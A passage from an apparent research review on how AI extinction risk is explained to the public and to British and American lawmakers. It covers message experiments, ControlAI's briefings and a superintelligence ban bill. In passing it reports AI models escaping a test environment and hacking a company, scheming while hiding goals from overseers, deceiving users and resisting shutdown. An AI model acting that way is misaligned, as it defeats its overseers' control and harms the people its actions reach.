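Policy attitudes shifted by 0.54 standard deviations on satellites but only 0.16 on science funding, even though people felt equally close to both risks. A campaigner therefore can't assume that making AI risk feel personal will win support for a law.

Making a danger seem close in time may do even less. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes an experiment in which Menon and Zhang told some Americans that human-level AI could come soon and others that it could come later. People who heard the early date were not significantly more alarmed, and policy preferences hardly changed. When the researchers combined all the dates, they found a modest rise in concern about unemployment. This result counts against the assumption, which campaigners often make, that the public would demand action if it knew how little time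 was left.

### Which messages people choose

Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to find out which themes would get people to act on AI. They are not neutral researchers, since two of the four work at the Seismic Foundation, one at the campaigning agency Blue State, and one at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They had also argued from psychology that messages about extinction would fail, so their test could confirm a strategy they already favoured.

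In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages, three for each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages at random, and the person chose the most and least compelling. A typical participant saw each message about three times. This method, called maximum difference scaling or MaxDiff, is useful when people would otherwise rate everything as "quite good".

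Messages about jobs did best, followed closely by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction came in the middle. People more often chose messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk came last overall. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but fourth of the six among people aged 18 to 24, so the paper's abstract overstates the result by calling it the weakest theme "across all demographics".

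The test measured which messages people preferred. It had no control group, and it did not measure whether anyone became more concerned, learned anything or signed a petition. Because the choice was forced, some message had to rank last even if all 18 were persuasive. The ranking of themes also depends on very few messages. The mental health theme's average was negative, but it would have been zero without one message, in which an AI therapist makes someone doubt what is real. The test included only three messages about existential risk, and others might have done better.

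Jobs was the most popular theme in the test. People in the accompanying focus groups also cared a great deal about jobs, but they rarely thought of the danger to their own job as a political matter. Many thought retraining was their own responsibility. A message can therefore outperform all the others in a test without leading people to contact their representatives.

It is also unclear what people mean by "compelling". For AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, two researchers polled about 570 Americans in four rounds. They asked for the probability that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment, showed each person one argument, and asked again. One of the eleven arguments was a placebo. It had the same introduction as the others, about how AI might threaten humanity, but the argument itself was only that AI might contribute a lot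 to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling.

In the main round of 500 people, 65 percent gave the same probability after reading, 20 percent raised it and 15 percent lowered it. On average, the real arguments raised it by only 1.3 percentage points. The researchers call the poll "small and scrappy", and answers varied with whether people typed a number, moved a slider or pressed a button. Even so, the small effect is a reason to doubt that a paragraph of argument will change public opinion.

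The argument from expert opinion did worst, although campaigners use it often. The wording may have reassured people, because it gave "5%" as an example of what experts believe, while half of the participants had started at 11 percent or above.

Citing warnings from the heads of AI companies also failed to persuade part of the public in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). In late July, the research firm ran dial tests, in which focus group members turn a dial to show their reaction as they listen to a script. The script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

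For the August groups, the firm replaced the warnings with an account of one of the July break-ins, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect", including among conservatives. However, the comparison is not an experiment. The August groups consisted of different people, and the firm had also changed other parts of the script. It dropped the claim that AI makes people dumber and acknowledged that the danger sounds like science fiction.

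The result still makes sense, because listeners can examine an incident but have to take a chief executive's word for a prediction, and they may suspect the motive. Messages citing expert agreement may work better where experts do agree. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which such messages increased support for AI, but experts have no comparable consensus on extinction.

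### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a public event at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on extinction by AI. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned Soares for about 35 minutes and raised objections. One was that language models may understand human goals better than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions at the end.

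The organisers of a public event asked attendees, before and after it, for the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares compare the answers of the 89 people whose two surveys they could match. The mean estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent.

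| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Estimate rose (%) | Same (%) | Estimate fell (%) | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60 | 40 | 0 | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39 | 52 | 10 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22 | 75 | 3 | +3 |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0 | 80 | 20 | −4 |
| Everyone | 89 | 33 | 61 | 7 | +6 |

The pattern is what one would expect if the event taught newcomers arguments that others already knew, but the design can't confirm this. The event had no control group, so the rise may partly reflect how people answer the same question twice in an hour, or a wish to please the speaker. The organisers asked about familiarity only afterwards, when people impressed by the talk might have underestimated how much they had known before it. The fall among experts also comes from only two people.

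The audience was also self-selected, and Soares had an interest in the result because he was the speaker, co-wrote both the book and the paper, and heads an organisation that exists to spread this view. Kestin and Soares discuss the self-selection and the possible social pressure.

The paper's interpretation of the confidence scores is more doubtful. Mean confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, with the largest rise, 0.80, among people who had known only a little. The paper takes this as a sign that people had truly updated their beliefs. But experts disagree widely on this question, so someone who has learned more about it could reasonably become less sure. A newcomer who is more certain after an hour may have understood the argument, or may not yet have heard the best replies to it.

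### What readers understand afterwards

Most of these researchers measured worry, probability or preference. The FrameWorks Institute, an American organisation that studies how to explain social issues, also measured understanding in *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), which few other projects have done. Across three survey experiments, described in its *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), the institute randomly assigned 7,867 American adults to read a short message or to go straight to the questions. Readers had to keep the message on screen for at least 30 seconds before rating their agreement with a series of statements.

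Some messages worked. After reading that people choose the data, design the programs and interpret the results, participants were less likely to believe that AI needs no humans to function. An explanation of how data reflects society helped them see how biased results can harm poorer people and communities of color. The institute also recommends a simple definition of AI, as computing that finds patterns in very large sets of data, but found that this definition alone did not teach people that AI can be biased. These results support explaining how a risk arises, whereas most of the New Zealand articles that Betts coded only named one.

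To measure understanding, however, researchers must decide which answers are correct, and on AI those decisions are open to dispute. In a pilot before these experiments, which ran from July 2022 to March 2023, the institute counted the statement that AI "can develop a consciousness" as a misconception, though philosophers still argue about it. The institute also recommends telling people that AI isn't aware or conscious as humans are. In focus groups and interviews, this statement reassured people who had feared that AI might one day take over. The institute counts that as progress because it moved the conversation away from "unrealized dystopian concerns".

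The reassurance is based on a mistake, because the argument for loss of control is about systems that pursue goals, whether or not they are conscious. People who stopped worrying because AI has no feelings had come to misunderstand that argument. The FrameWorks Institute's message directed attention to bias, as intended, but it may have left some participants less well informed about loss of control than before.

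A frightening text can also fail to change readers' belief in its central idea. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned packets of articles about AI to 900 Americans and kept the 815 who passed a reading test. Of those, 97 read a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts about catastrophic risks, including an excerpt that compared AI's possible power to that of nuclear weapons.

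Afterwards, these readers had a much lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing could make AI safe. The evidence was inconclusive on whether they became more worried about humans losing control. Hou and colleagues compared the Doomsday readers only with their own earlier answers, not with people who read other packets. They also changed the questions about testing and control between the two surveys, which could explain some of the change on testing. The result on AI's effect on society is firmer because that question stayed the same.

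If the loss of faith in safety testing is real, warnings could weaken support for one of the main remedies that campaigners propose. They could also increase support for stronger measures.

The experiment mainly tested whether human-sounding descriptions of AI mislead people. Some packets stated that nobody understands how the models "think", while others referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The wording made little or no difference to readers' immediate opinions. Writers might do better to spend their time on what an article explains than on choosing such verbs.

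These experiments measured only immediate effects. Hoes and Gilardi, Hou and colleagues, and the FrameWorks researchers all asked their questions in the same survey as the reading, and the Harvard audience answered before going home. An effect that lasts ten minutes would not help a campaign that wants people to follow a bill through a year of hearings. AI campaigners with research budgets should contact the same participants a month later and ask what they remember, which would be easy to do.

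### Persuading and informing

Ward's team said it was not judging whether raising concern is good, but campaigners have to make that judgement. Those who believe the public underestimates the danger tend to see any rise in concern as a gain in knowledge, and they have a reasonable case for vivid messages.

The first argument for telling one person's story is that it gives readers a reason to finish the article, and they can't learn from what they don't read. Numbers may also inform people less than they appear to, since few of us can feel the difference between a thousand victims and a million. Dietram Scheufele, who has studied framing for almost three decades, advises speakers to start from what the audience values. In European Science-Media Hub's *Interview with Prof Dietram A. Scheufele* (2026), he gives the example of American conservatives who talk about "energy independence" instead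 of climate change and arrive at the same policies. Every message is framed in some way, so speakers may as well choose a frame their listeners can use.

Scheufele's example doesn't transfer easily to AI. He says that the same conservatives also talk about "global competitiveness", and with AI that is a reason to build faster, which is the opposite of what most safety campaigners want. A speaker who appeals to it may win over the audience but strengthen the case for building faster.

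The main objection to vivid stories is that they work just as well for rare dangers as for common ones. People judge how often something happens partly by how easily they can recall an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that people who hear about a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot may therefore think such deaths are more common than they are. They still recommend such stories for raising the salience of AI, "regardless of how common they may be". Used this way, the stories persuade listeners but leave them with a worse estimate of the risk than they had before.

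Experiments that score messages only by how well they persuade can reward false claims. For *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), Blue Rose Research tested more than a thousand short videos and scored them by how much they increased support for Democrats. Its sample script, an example of the populist approach that did best, begins with the claim that AI "is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs" within five years. The slides give no source for this figure. ITIF, an American technology think tank that disagrees with the firm's politics, says in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) that the figure has no credible basis and calls the exercise "optimizing disinformation". That criticism is fair with respect to the 75 percent figure.

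Including counterarguments may also remove the effect. In its first round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimate of the risk while 7 raised it. When the researchers removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. A campaign that measures success by concern therefore has a reason to omit counterarguments. But people will eventually hear them, probably from an opponent, without having had a chance to consider the replies. The Harvard audience heard both objections and replies, and their estimates still rose, but the lack of a control group makes this only weak evidence that two-sided messages can persuade.

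In November 2026, MIRI launched a campaign against superintelligence with a video for cinemas. rcc (2026), in *rcc's Shortform*, complained that neither the video nor the campaign's website defines superintelligence, and that the video doesn't explain why it would threaten anyone. rcc argued that viewers already think extinction is bad, so appealing to that feeling changes nothing unless they can see what superintelligence has to do with extinction. Caleb Biddulph replied that many people respond better when the emotion comes first and the explanation later, and that films such as *The Terminator* have already made the idea familiar. rcc agreed that emotion is a good way to begin, but wanted the link between superintelligence and extinction stated.

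That is a good standard, and an advertisement can meet it in one sentence by saying that companies are trying to build systems that outsmart us and don't know how to make such systems do what we want. Viewers can disagree with that claim, ask for evidence or look it up, which they can't easily do with a picture of everything they love under threat.

Real incidents are probably a campaigner's best material, since they are vivid and listeners can check them. Campaigners still need to explain the circumstances, though. People had disabled some of the guardrails before the July break-ins, and leaving that out gives a false impression. Campaigners may not need an incident to win support. In July, before Engagious added the break-in to its script, participants supported all six policies it tested, such as mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

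A better measure of how well a message informs people would be whether they can then explain how the harm would happen, give the best objection to that account, and say what evidence would change their mind. Someone could pass this test and remain unworried. In one forecasting project, sceptics and worried participants studied each other's reasons closely and worked together to find out why they disagreed about existential risk from AI. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, while the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 percent, which was still more than a hundred times higher.

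## Explaining AI risk to lawmakers: a field experiment, a survey and briefing records

Campaigners can reach lawmakers without going through the public, by emailing a legislator's office or asking for a meeting. Legislators have a practical reason to listen because they may have to vote on an AI bill, but they also have dozens of other subjects to follow.

### What officials say they know

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of elected officials from US counties, municipalities and townships. The first received 524 replies in spring 2022, and the second received 504 a year later, after the release of ChatGPT. Just over half of the officials (the paper gives both 52 and 54 percent) said they would not feel adequately informed if they had to make decisions about AI in their job, and about 30 percent said they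 would.

Many lawmakers still had firm views. Between the two surveys, agreement that the government should regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 percent overall and from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans. The share who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35 to 55 percent. Each survey had its own sample, so some of the change may come from who happened to reply, but the change is too large to be mostly chance. Annenberg found the same pattern among the public.

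Officials who feel informed may know less than those who are more modest about their knowledge. The questions about AI's effects also left out loss of control, though they ranged from surveillance and jobs to war between great powers, so they can't be used to estimate how many officials had heard of it.

British MPs were no more confident. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), conducted by YouGov, found that 44 percent of MPs felt optimistic about AI, but only 23 percent felt they understood its implications for citizens and society. At least a fifth of MPs were therefore optimistic about AI without feeling that they understood those implications.

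Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) describes a more recent but much smaller poll, which 40 members of Ohio's legislature answered in March 2026. Most used AI in their work and thought it made them more efficient, but they were undecided about how to regulate it or who should. Using a chatbot seems to teach lawmakers, like the public, little about policy.

### An experiment with 7,300 legislative offices

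In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) tested whether legislators' offices respond better to facts about AI or to a story. Their preregistered field experiment studied the offices during their normal work. In late 2021, they and an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices across the United States, randomly assigning each office one of six emails.

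Some offices got an email with a story, such as that of Robert Williams, who was wrongfully arrested after a facial recognition error. Others got expert information with fact sheets. The control group got only basic facts about the think tank and a link to its website. Each kind of email came in two versions, one about ethical and social questions and the other about the economy and international competition.

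Schiff and Schiff then counted clicks on the links and recorded who registered for or attended a webinar for legislators that December. Compared with the control emails, expert information increased engagement by 28 percent and stories increased it by 34 percent, a difference too small to show that either worked better. These increases are relative, so if 10 percent of the control offices had engaged, about 13 percent of the others would have.

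The ethical and economic versions did equally well, and Schiff and Schiff report that this held in both parties. This suggests that the common assumption that politicians will only listen to talk of AI if it concerns jobs or China is wrong.

The experiment didn't test what legislative offices learned, so its data don't support the researchers' suggestion that stories help legislators "get up to speed quickly". A click shows only that somebody in the office, possibly an aide, was curious. The experiment also didn't measure votes. It took place a year before ChatGPT's release, and neither version of the emails focused on extinction or loss of control. An email about human extinction might attract more or fewer clicks than one about a wrongful arrest.

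Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged more, as did those in states that had not yet passed any laws on AI. These characteristics were not randomly assigned, so other differences between the states could explain both results. If the first result is right, though, informing lawmakers by email will be hardest in the legislatures with the least staff support, because they are the least likely to accept outside help.

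Schiff and Schiff followed the experiment with a survey of the same legislators. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff report in *How New Issues Become Polarized* that only 129 people, about 2 percent, took part. These respondents were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues. Seventy-three percent considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern, with little difference between the parties. The parties disagreed more about whom to listen to. Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did, but both parties put academics second out of seven groups on ethical and social questions. Researchers may therefore be more acceptable messengers than companies or campaign groups.

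### ControlAI's meetings with British parliamentarians

The most detailed record of anyone explaining extinction risk to lawmakers comes from ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. Leticia García Martínez, who leads its work with the British parliament, describes 140 introductory briefings held between September 2024 and February 2026 in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. Parliamentarians attended 126 of them, and only staff attended the other 14. About two in five briefings were for MPs, about a third were for members of the House of Lords, and the rest were for members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

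An earlier post, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025), covers roughly the first half of this period. About 80 to 85 percent of the parliamentarians were only "somewhat familiar" with AI, mostly from occasionally using a chatbot for tasks such as writing a speech. García Martínez presumably judged this from conversation, so the figure is only a rough estimate.

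Parliamentarians' offices cannot easily make up for this lack of knowledge. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom mainly handle constituents' problems, and some members of the Lords have no staff at all. Several people told ControlAI that technology companies often approached them about the benefits of AI, and that they were glad of the chance to ask "silly questions" about the risks. An American advocate quoted by García Martínez found similar gaps in Washington. One member of Congress did not know that people can't simply read how a language model works, and the head of a district office wanted help explaining what a data center is.

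ControlAI asked the lawmakers it briefed to support a public statement calling for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. The statement cites warnings of extinction from Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads, and describes superintelligence as a threat to national and global security. About one in three of the lawmakers briefed by May 2025 signed, although staff and MPs who saw the statement early on had predicted that nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction". More than 100 parliamentarians had signed by February 2026, and ControlAI (2026) now puts the share of briefed lawmakers who sign at about one in two.

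This result counts against Trippenbach's expectation that people will reject messages about extinction, at least when politicians hear them in private meetings and can ask questions. But about half of the politicians who heard them didn't sign, and ControlAI's posts include little about why.

García Martínez says the first ten signatures were the hardest to get. After 40 or 50, supporters began to introduce colleagues, and some parliamentarians got involved without ControlAI contacting them. This fits research described in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*. When American legislators join a new committee, the colleagues who usually sponsor bills with them start voting with them more often on that committee's subjects. Following a better-informed colleague is a sensible way to save time, but it also means that later supporters may have understood less than the first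 ten.

### Two ways to begin a briefing

García Martínez compares two ways for an adviser to open a meeting with a parliamentarian they have never met. One is to say, "AI poses an extinction risk." The parliamentarian will probably ask how, and the adviser then has to prove the claim from the beginning. Talk of AI escaping its developers also sounds abrupt to someone who doesn't know how AI is made.

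The adviser can instead say that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies called in 2023 for the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a priority. The adviser hands over the list of signatories to the Statement on AI Risk and explains who Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are. While reading it, the parliamentarian sometimes remarks that even Bill Gates signed. The adviser admits to having been surprised too, asks what could be worrying these people, and then begins to explain the risk.

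García Martínez strongly prefers the second opening, but this judgement comes from experience, not from a test that randomly assigned openings to meetings. Evidence from the public suggests the opposite, since appeals to authority did badly in AI Impacts' poll and with the conservatives in Engagious' groups. Lawmakers may react differently because they have to defend their position in public. If a local reporter asks about human extinction, a politician can point to a list of eminent names more easily than explain instrumental convergence.

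Some parliamentarians suspect that company heads exaggerate the danger to attract investors. ControlAI replies that Hinton left Google to speak freely, and that some employees were willing to give up shares worth millions. This answers the suspicion about motives but doesn't establish whether the warnings are right.

More seriously, a lawmaker may trust the names and support the campaign without understanding the risk. ControlAI's statement makes this easy because it gives no mechanism for the risk and mentions no expert who disagrees. One reader of García Martínez's second post complained that the difference between "specialised" and "superintelligent" AI is unclear. After all, a specialised system may already be better than any human at its one task.

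In ControlAI's defence, politicians also rely on experts when they vote on medicines or nuclear reactors, which is reasonable where specialists largely agree. Specialists disagree about extinction, so a lawmaker who relies on them also needs to know how they are divided. ControlAI could add this in one sentence without weakening its case much, since even a 5 percent chance of extinction, the researchers' median estimate, is alarming.

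García Martínez doesn't want briefings to end with the list of names. The earlier post warns that a dense argument can persuade someone in the room but be "quickly forgotten", and that politicians won't speak on a subject they can't explain in their own words. It recommends short phrases such as "AI is grown, not built". Programmers write ordinary software line by line, but AI developers train a network on data and can't easily inspect what it has learned. The phrase conveys why developers may not know what their systems will do, but explaining why a system would resist control takes the further argument about goals.

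Some of that argument has reached Parliament. *A pause on superintelligent AI?*, lovkush's account of a House of Lords debate, describes two routes to catastrophe. In an "intelligence explosion", a system improves its own design so quickly that people can't intervene. The other route is power-seeking, a version of the instrumental convergence argument. Both explain how a catastrophe could happen, and a sceptic could question either one.

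According to the same account, a majority of AI researchers in a 2022 survey gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. In the 2023 survey, a majority did so only on the narrower question about loss of control, so whether "a majority" is accurate depends on which question the speaker means.

### What makes the risk hard to explain

Many parliamentarians and staff had seen only unimpressive AI. One staff member told ControlAI that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" People with that experience struggle to imagine a system that outwits its developers. García Martínez tries to help them with evidence, such as a 2024 experiment by the research group Apollo Research on "scheming", in which a model pursues a goal while hiding this from its overseers. Such a system has probably become easier to imagine since then, because AI has improved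 and the July break-ins gave campaigners a case from outside a laboratory.

Jargon such as "frontier systems" and "jailbreaking" also confused people. Plain words solve only part of this problem, because a listener may not know a fact that the argument depends on. Parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that when AI systems deceive their users or resist shutdown, no engineer programmed them to. Without knowing that, they would naturally assume the company could find the faulty line of code and delete it.

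Some assumed that a system could scheme only if it were conscious or evil. García Martínez answers that the system only has to work out that the strategy its developer intended isn't the best one for its own long-term goal. A chess program sets traps without feeling anything about its opponent. Some participants in the FrameWorks Institute's research were reassured by the same mistaken belief. Advisers should probably correct it before anyone raises it, because a listener who holds it may stop taking the argument seriously.

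One parliamentarian trusted company boards to halt anything too dangerous, saying "That is what boards are for!" Advisers reply by asking whether boards always prevent harm. Others were fatalistic and asked how governments could manage something as powerful as AI if they couldn't even keep videos of suicides off the internet. ControlAI answers that nobody can uninvent a technology after its release, so governments should act before then. This argument works on people who think regulation usually comes too late, but it doesn't answer those who think governments regulate technology badly whenever they try.

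ControlAI tries to make regulation sound ordinary by comparing AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must show that their products are safe before the public uses them. The comparison is easy to remember and repeat. It is weakest on loss of control, because engineers can calculate the load a bridge must carry, but nobody has an equivalent test for whether a future AI system would stay under human control. Campaigners can argue that this is why companies shouldn't build such a system, while opponents can argue that requiring a safety test nobody knows how to pass amounts to a ban.

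Even when the explanation worked, lawmakers sometimes had no clear way to act on it. One parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" An MP can press for a better bus service in their constituency but can't single-handedly stop companies in California from building superintelligence. García Martínez has since brought up practical steps earlier in each meeting.

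García Martínez had expected Conservative and Labour politicians to react differently, but found that their backgrounds mattered more than their party. Lawmakers asked different questions depending on whether they had studied computer science, had worked on environmental agreements or had a child in the technology industry. The lack of a party divide may also be partly due to how general ControlAI's request was.

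One of the American case studies by Jacobson and colleagues covers a 2019 bill in Idaho's legislature on software that helps courts decide whom to release before trial. Supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased, and an opponent called the bill a "solution in search of a problem". The bill's sponsor then emphasised transparency instead, and the legislature dropped the requirement to show that the software was free from bias. The revised bill, which gave the public access to information about the software, passed unanimously. Lawmakers from both parties could agree that nobody should make decisions with a secret formula, but talk of bias revived an old argument about race. Politicians who agree that powerful AI needs "binding regulation" may likewise split once someone proposes a particular rule.

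### Jack Clark on rival experts and missing feedback

In a 2025 essay, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes a problem that even well-informed lawmakers face. He imagines a senior official who starts the day thinking about a war in Europe, rising prices, and intelligence reports of planned attacks. An earnest young researcher then arrives and says that something like a god will emerge from a computer within two years, and that everyone will die unless the official acts now. People who hold such views often don't realise how strange they sound.

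The official can't simply ask the experts, because each camp thinks the other is badly wrong. The official also gets little feedback. If they act and no catastrophe follows, they can't tell whether the policy worked. Most people will never have known about the danger, and many of those who did will say there wasn't any. Even the researcher who asked for the policy is likely to call it the minimum needed to buy time, and to ask for more.

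Most policies give politicians more evidence. A minister who lowers a speed limit can compare road deaths before and after, and can raise the limit again if nothing improves. Nobody can learn this way from a disaster that would be final. Clark's argument helps explain why governments' measures seem so small compared with the danger campaigners describe, without assuming officials are stupid or corrupt.

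It applies less to narrower policies. If a government requires companies to report serious incidents or allow outside testing, officials can read the reports and judge within a year whether the rule is useful. Such rules also give lawmakers better evidence for deciding between the rival experts. But someone who expects superintelligence within two years will think these rules are far too slow.

Clark's company, Anthropic, is one of the companies building the technology, and it benefits if people see inaction as understandable. The argument is still sound, since it would apply equally if Anthropic did not exist.

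### From signatures to a bill

Lawmakers began to discuss superintelligence publicly as ControlAI's list of supporters grew. In December 2025, several MPs used debates and newspaper articles to call for a prohibition. In January 2026, members of the House of Lords raised the subject in two debates, one of them on an international moratorium.

The government's replies were noncommittal. On 26 January it told the Lords that people still disagree about what superintelligence is and whether anyone can achieve it, according to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). A week later Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who works with ControlAI's campaign, asked when superintelligence might arrive. Parallel Parliament (2026) records a minister's answer that some experts expect AI to exceed human capabilities by 2030, with significant effects on Britain's economy and national security.

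In March, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, and 11 co-sponsors from three parties proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment would let the government order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. ControlAI says it advised on the text.

Sobel went further on 8 September by introducing a bill to ban superintelligence. ControlAI drafted it, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. The bill defines superintelligence as a system that could seriously damage British security because it can evade or overpower the human authorities responsible for it. It is hard to establish whether a system could do this before it is built, so the provisions for officials to monitor and restrict precursors may matter more than the ban itself. Offenders could face large fines or prison, and the government would have to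 seek a worldwide ban.

Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 MPs and peers signed a letter asking the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's bill. They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Sobel introduced it under a procedure that lets an MP make a short speech for a new law, and such bills rarely pass without government help. Its second reading, the first full debate, was set for 13 November.

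ControlAI's original statement asked only for binding regulation, so its signatories should not all be described as supporters of the ban. By May, 93 MPs and peers had signed it, compared with about 70 who signed the September letter. This difference doesn't prove that support fell when the request became specific, because the two lists may contain different people and the letter came together quickly.

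### Comparison with eight other campaigns

A list of 125 names is hard to judge without knowing what other campaigns achieve. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza) compares ControlAI with eight British campaigns on other subjects. The evaluation is only partly independent, because its two authors belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded and that works with ControlAI. ControlAI also commented on the draft. The authors disclose all of this.

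| Campaign | Aim | Support counted | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Binding regulation of the most powerful AI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months |
| Zero Hour | A climate and nature bill | 246 parliamentarians | 5.5 years |
| People's Pledge | A referendum on EU membership | 87 MPs | 12 months |
| The Big Ask | A binding climate law | 412 MPs, on a parliamentary motion | 3.5 years |
| Conservative Environment Network | Conservative support for environmental principles | More than 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years |
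| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | Opposition to net zero policies | About 50 MPs | 3 years |
| Results UK | International development | More than 375 members of parliamentary groups | 40 years |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign | Palestinian rights | 1,152 local councillors | 2 months |
| Greenpeace Climate Vote | Votes for climate action | 223,737 voters | 12 months |

lgonza calculates that ControlAI gained about 94 parliamentarians a year with only three people working on British lawmakers, and concludes that only the People's Pledge and the Big Ask matched its speed. Both had advantages that ControlAI lacked, such as well-connected founders or a large organisation behind them. ControlAI started with no contacts in Parliament, and its subject was much less familiar to politicians than climate change or Europe.

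The comparison favours ControlAI, however, because its total includes peers and members of the devolved legislatures. Its 93 signatories from Westminster are split almost equally between the two houses, so about 46 are MPs, or 35 a year. Zero Hour also gained about 35 MPs a year, and the People's Pledge gained 87. The evaluation also counts from December 2024, but García Martínez dates the first briefings to that September, and counting from then lowers the overall rate from 94 a year to about 75. It is still impressive that three people recruited this many lawmakers to such a strange cause, but the claim that ControlAI was faster than almost every other campaign depends on counting lawmakers who aren't MPs.

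The evaluation's figures also suggest that many supporters signed without a briefing. According to the evaluation, ControlAI held just over 160 meetings, and 48.5 percent of the politicians it met who did not already support it went on to sign. That would produce about 80 signatures, so some 45 would have come by other routes, such as an email or a colleague's recommendation. Those supporters may have read about the subject themselves, but ControlAI had no chance to explain it to them first.

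After lawmakers signed, the Big Ask helped bring about the Climate Change Act of 2008, and the evaluation credits the People's Pledge with a part in constitutional change. The evaluation notes that both campaigns also built public support, and about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs for the Big Ask. ControlAI's briefings have produced signatures quickly but no law so far. ControlAI has also begun to build public support through a website that helps people email their representatives, but those emails account for only five to ten of its parliamentary supporters.

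The evaluation also recommends more money for ControlAI as one of the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction. A count of signatures isn't enough to support that recommendation, because a donor would also need to know how much a signature raises the chance of a good law and how much that law would reduce the risk.

### Did the briefings make the difference?

ControlAI's briefings had no control group, so nobody knows how many of these lawmakers would have become concerned about superintelligence anyway. Lawmakers who accept a meeting about AI are probably more interested in it than those who ignore the invitation. They were also all reading the news, which could also have influenced them. García Martínez acknowledges that sexualised deepfakes led some parliamentarians to question existing law, and that the pace of AI development made the issue feel more immediate.

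The July 2026 break-ins may have done more than ControlAI to win support for the bill, though ControlAI deserves credit for having a text and a sponsor ready. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026), published in *Fortune*, describes growing concern among politicians in London shortly after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-ins. When a committee of MPs questioned the AI minister on 4 September, it asked first about the escape of OpenAI's agents (Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Sobel introduced the bill four days later.

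Sobel had other reasons to work on AI. As chair of Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, Sobel called that same month for a new AI law and a single regulator. The committee's announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), stresses people's right to know when AI plays a part in decisions about them, a very different concern from extinction.

Politeness is another problem with self-reports. García Martínez says that parliamentarians never tell a visitor that a meeting was a waste of time, and pays more attention to what they do afterwards, such as signing or introducing a colleague. These actions measure support better than compliments do, but they don't measure understanding. ControlAI also uses its results to ask donors for money, which gives it a reason to describe its meetings favourably.

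ControlAI could learn much more about the effect of its briefings by choosing at random which lawmakers to invite first. This would take little extra effort, because it is expanding into new countries and can't meet every lawmaker at once. Six months later, researchers could compare the speeches, questions and votes of everyone in the first group, including those who declined, with those of lawmakers not yet invited. Political scientists have run similar experiments on other subjects. Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, randomly assigned members of an American state legislature to receive research on pending proposals. Zelizer (2018), in *Legislating while Learning*, used field experiments to study how staff briefings and colleagues' cues affect legislators' positions.

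Supporters would talk to lawmakers on the waiting list, which would make the briefings' effect look smaller than it was. ControlAI could partly avoid this by assigning whole parties or regions to the same group. Someone outside the organisation could test whether the briefings inform lawmakers as well as persuade them by telephoning both groups and asking how AI might escape human control, and why some experts think it won't.

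## Citizens' panels and public consultations, and whether governments respond

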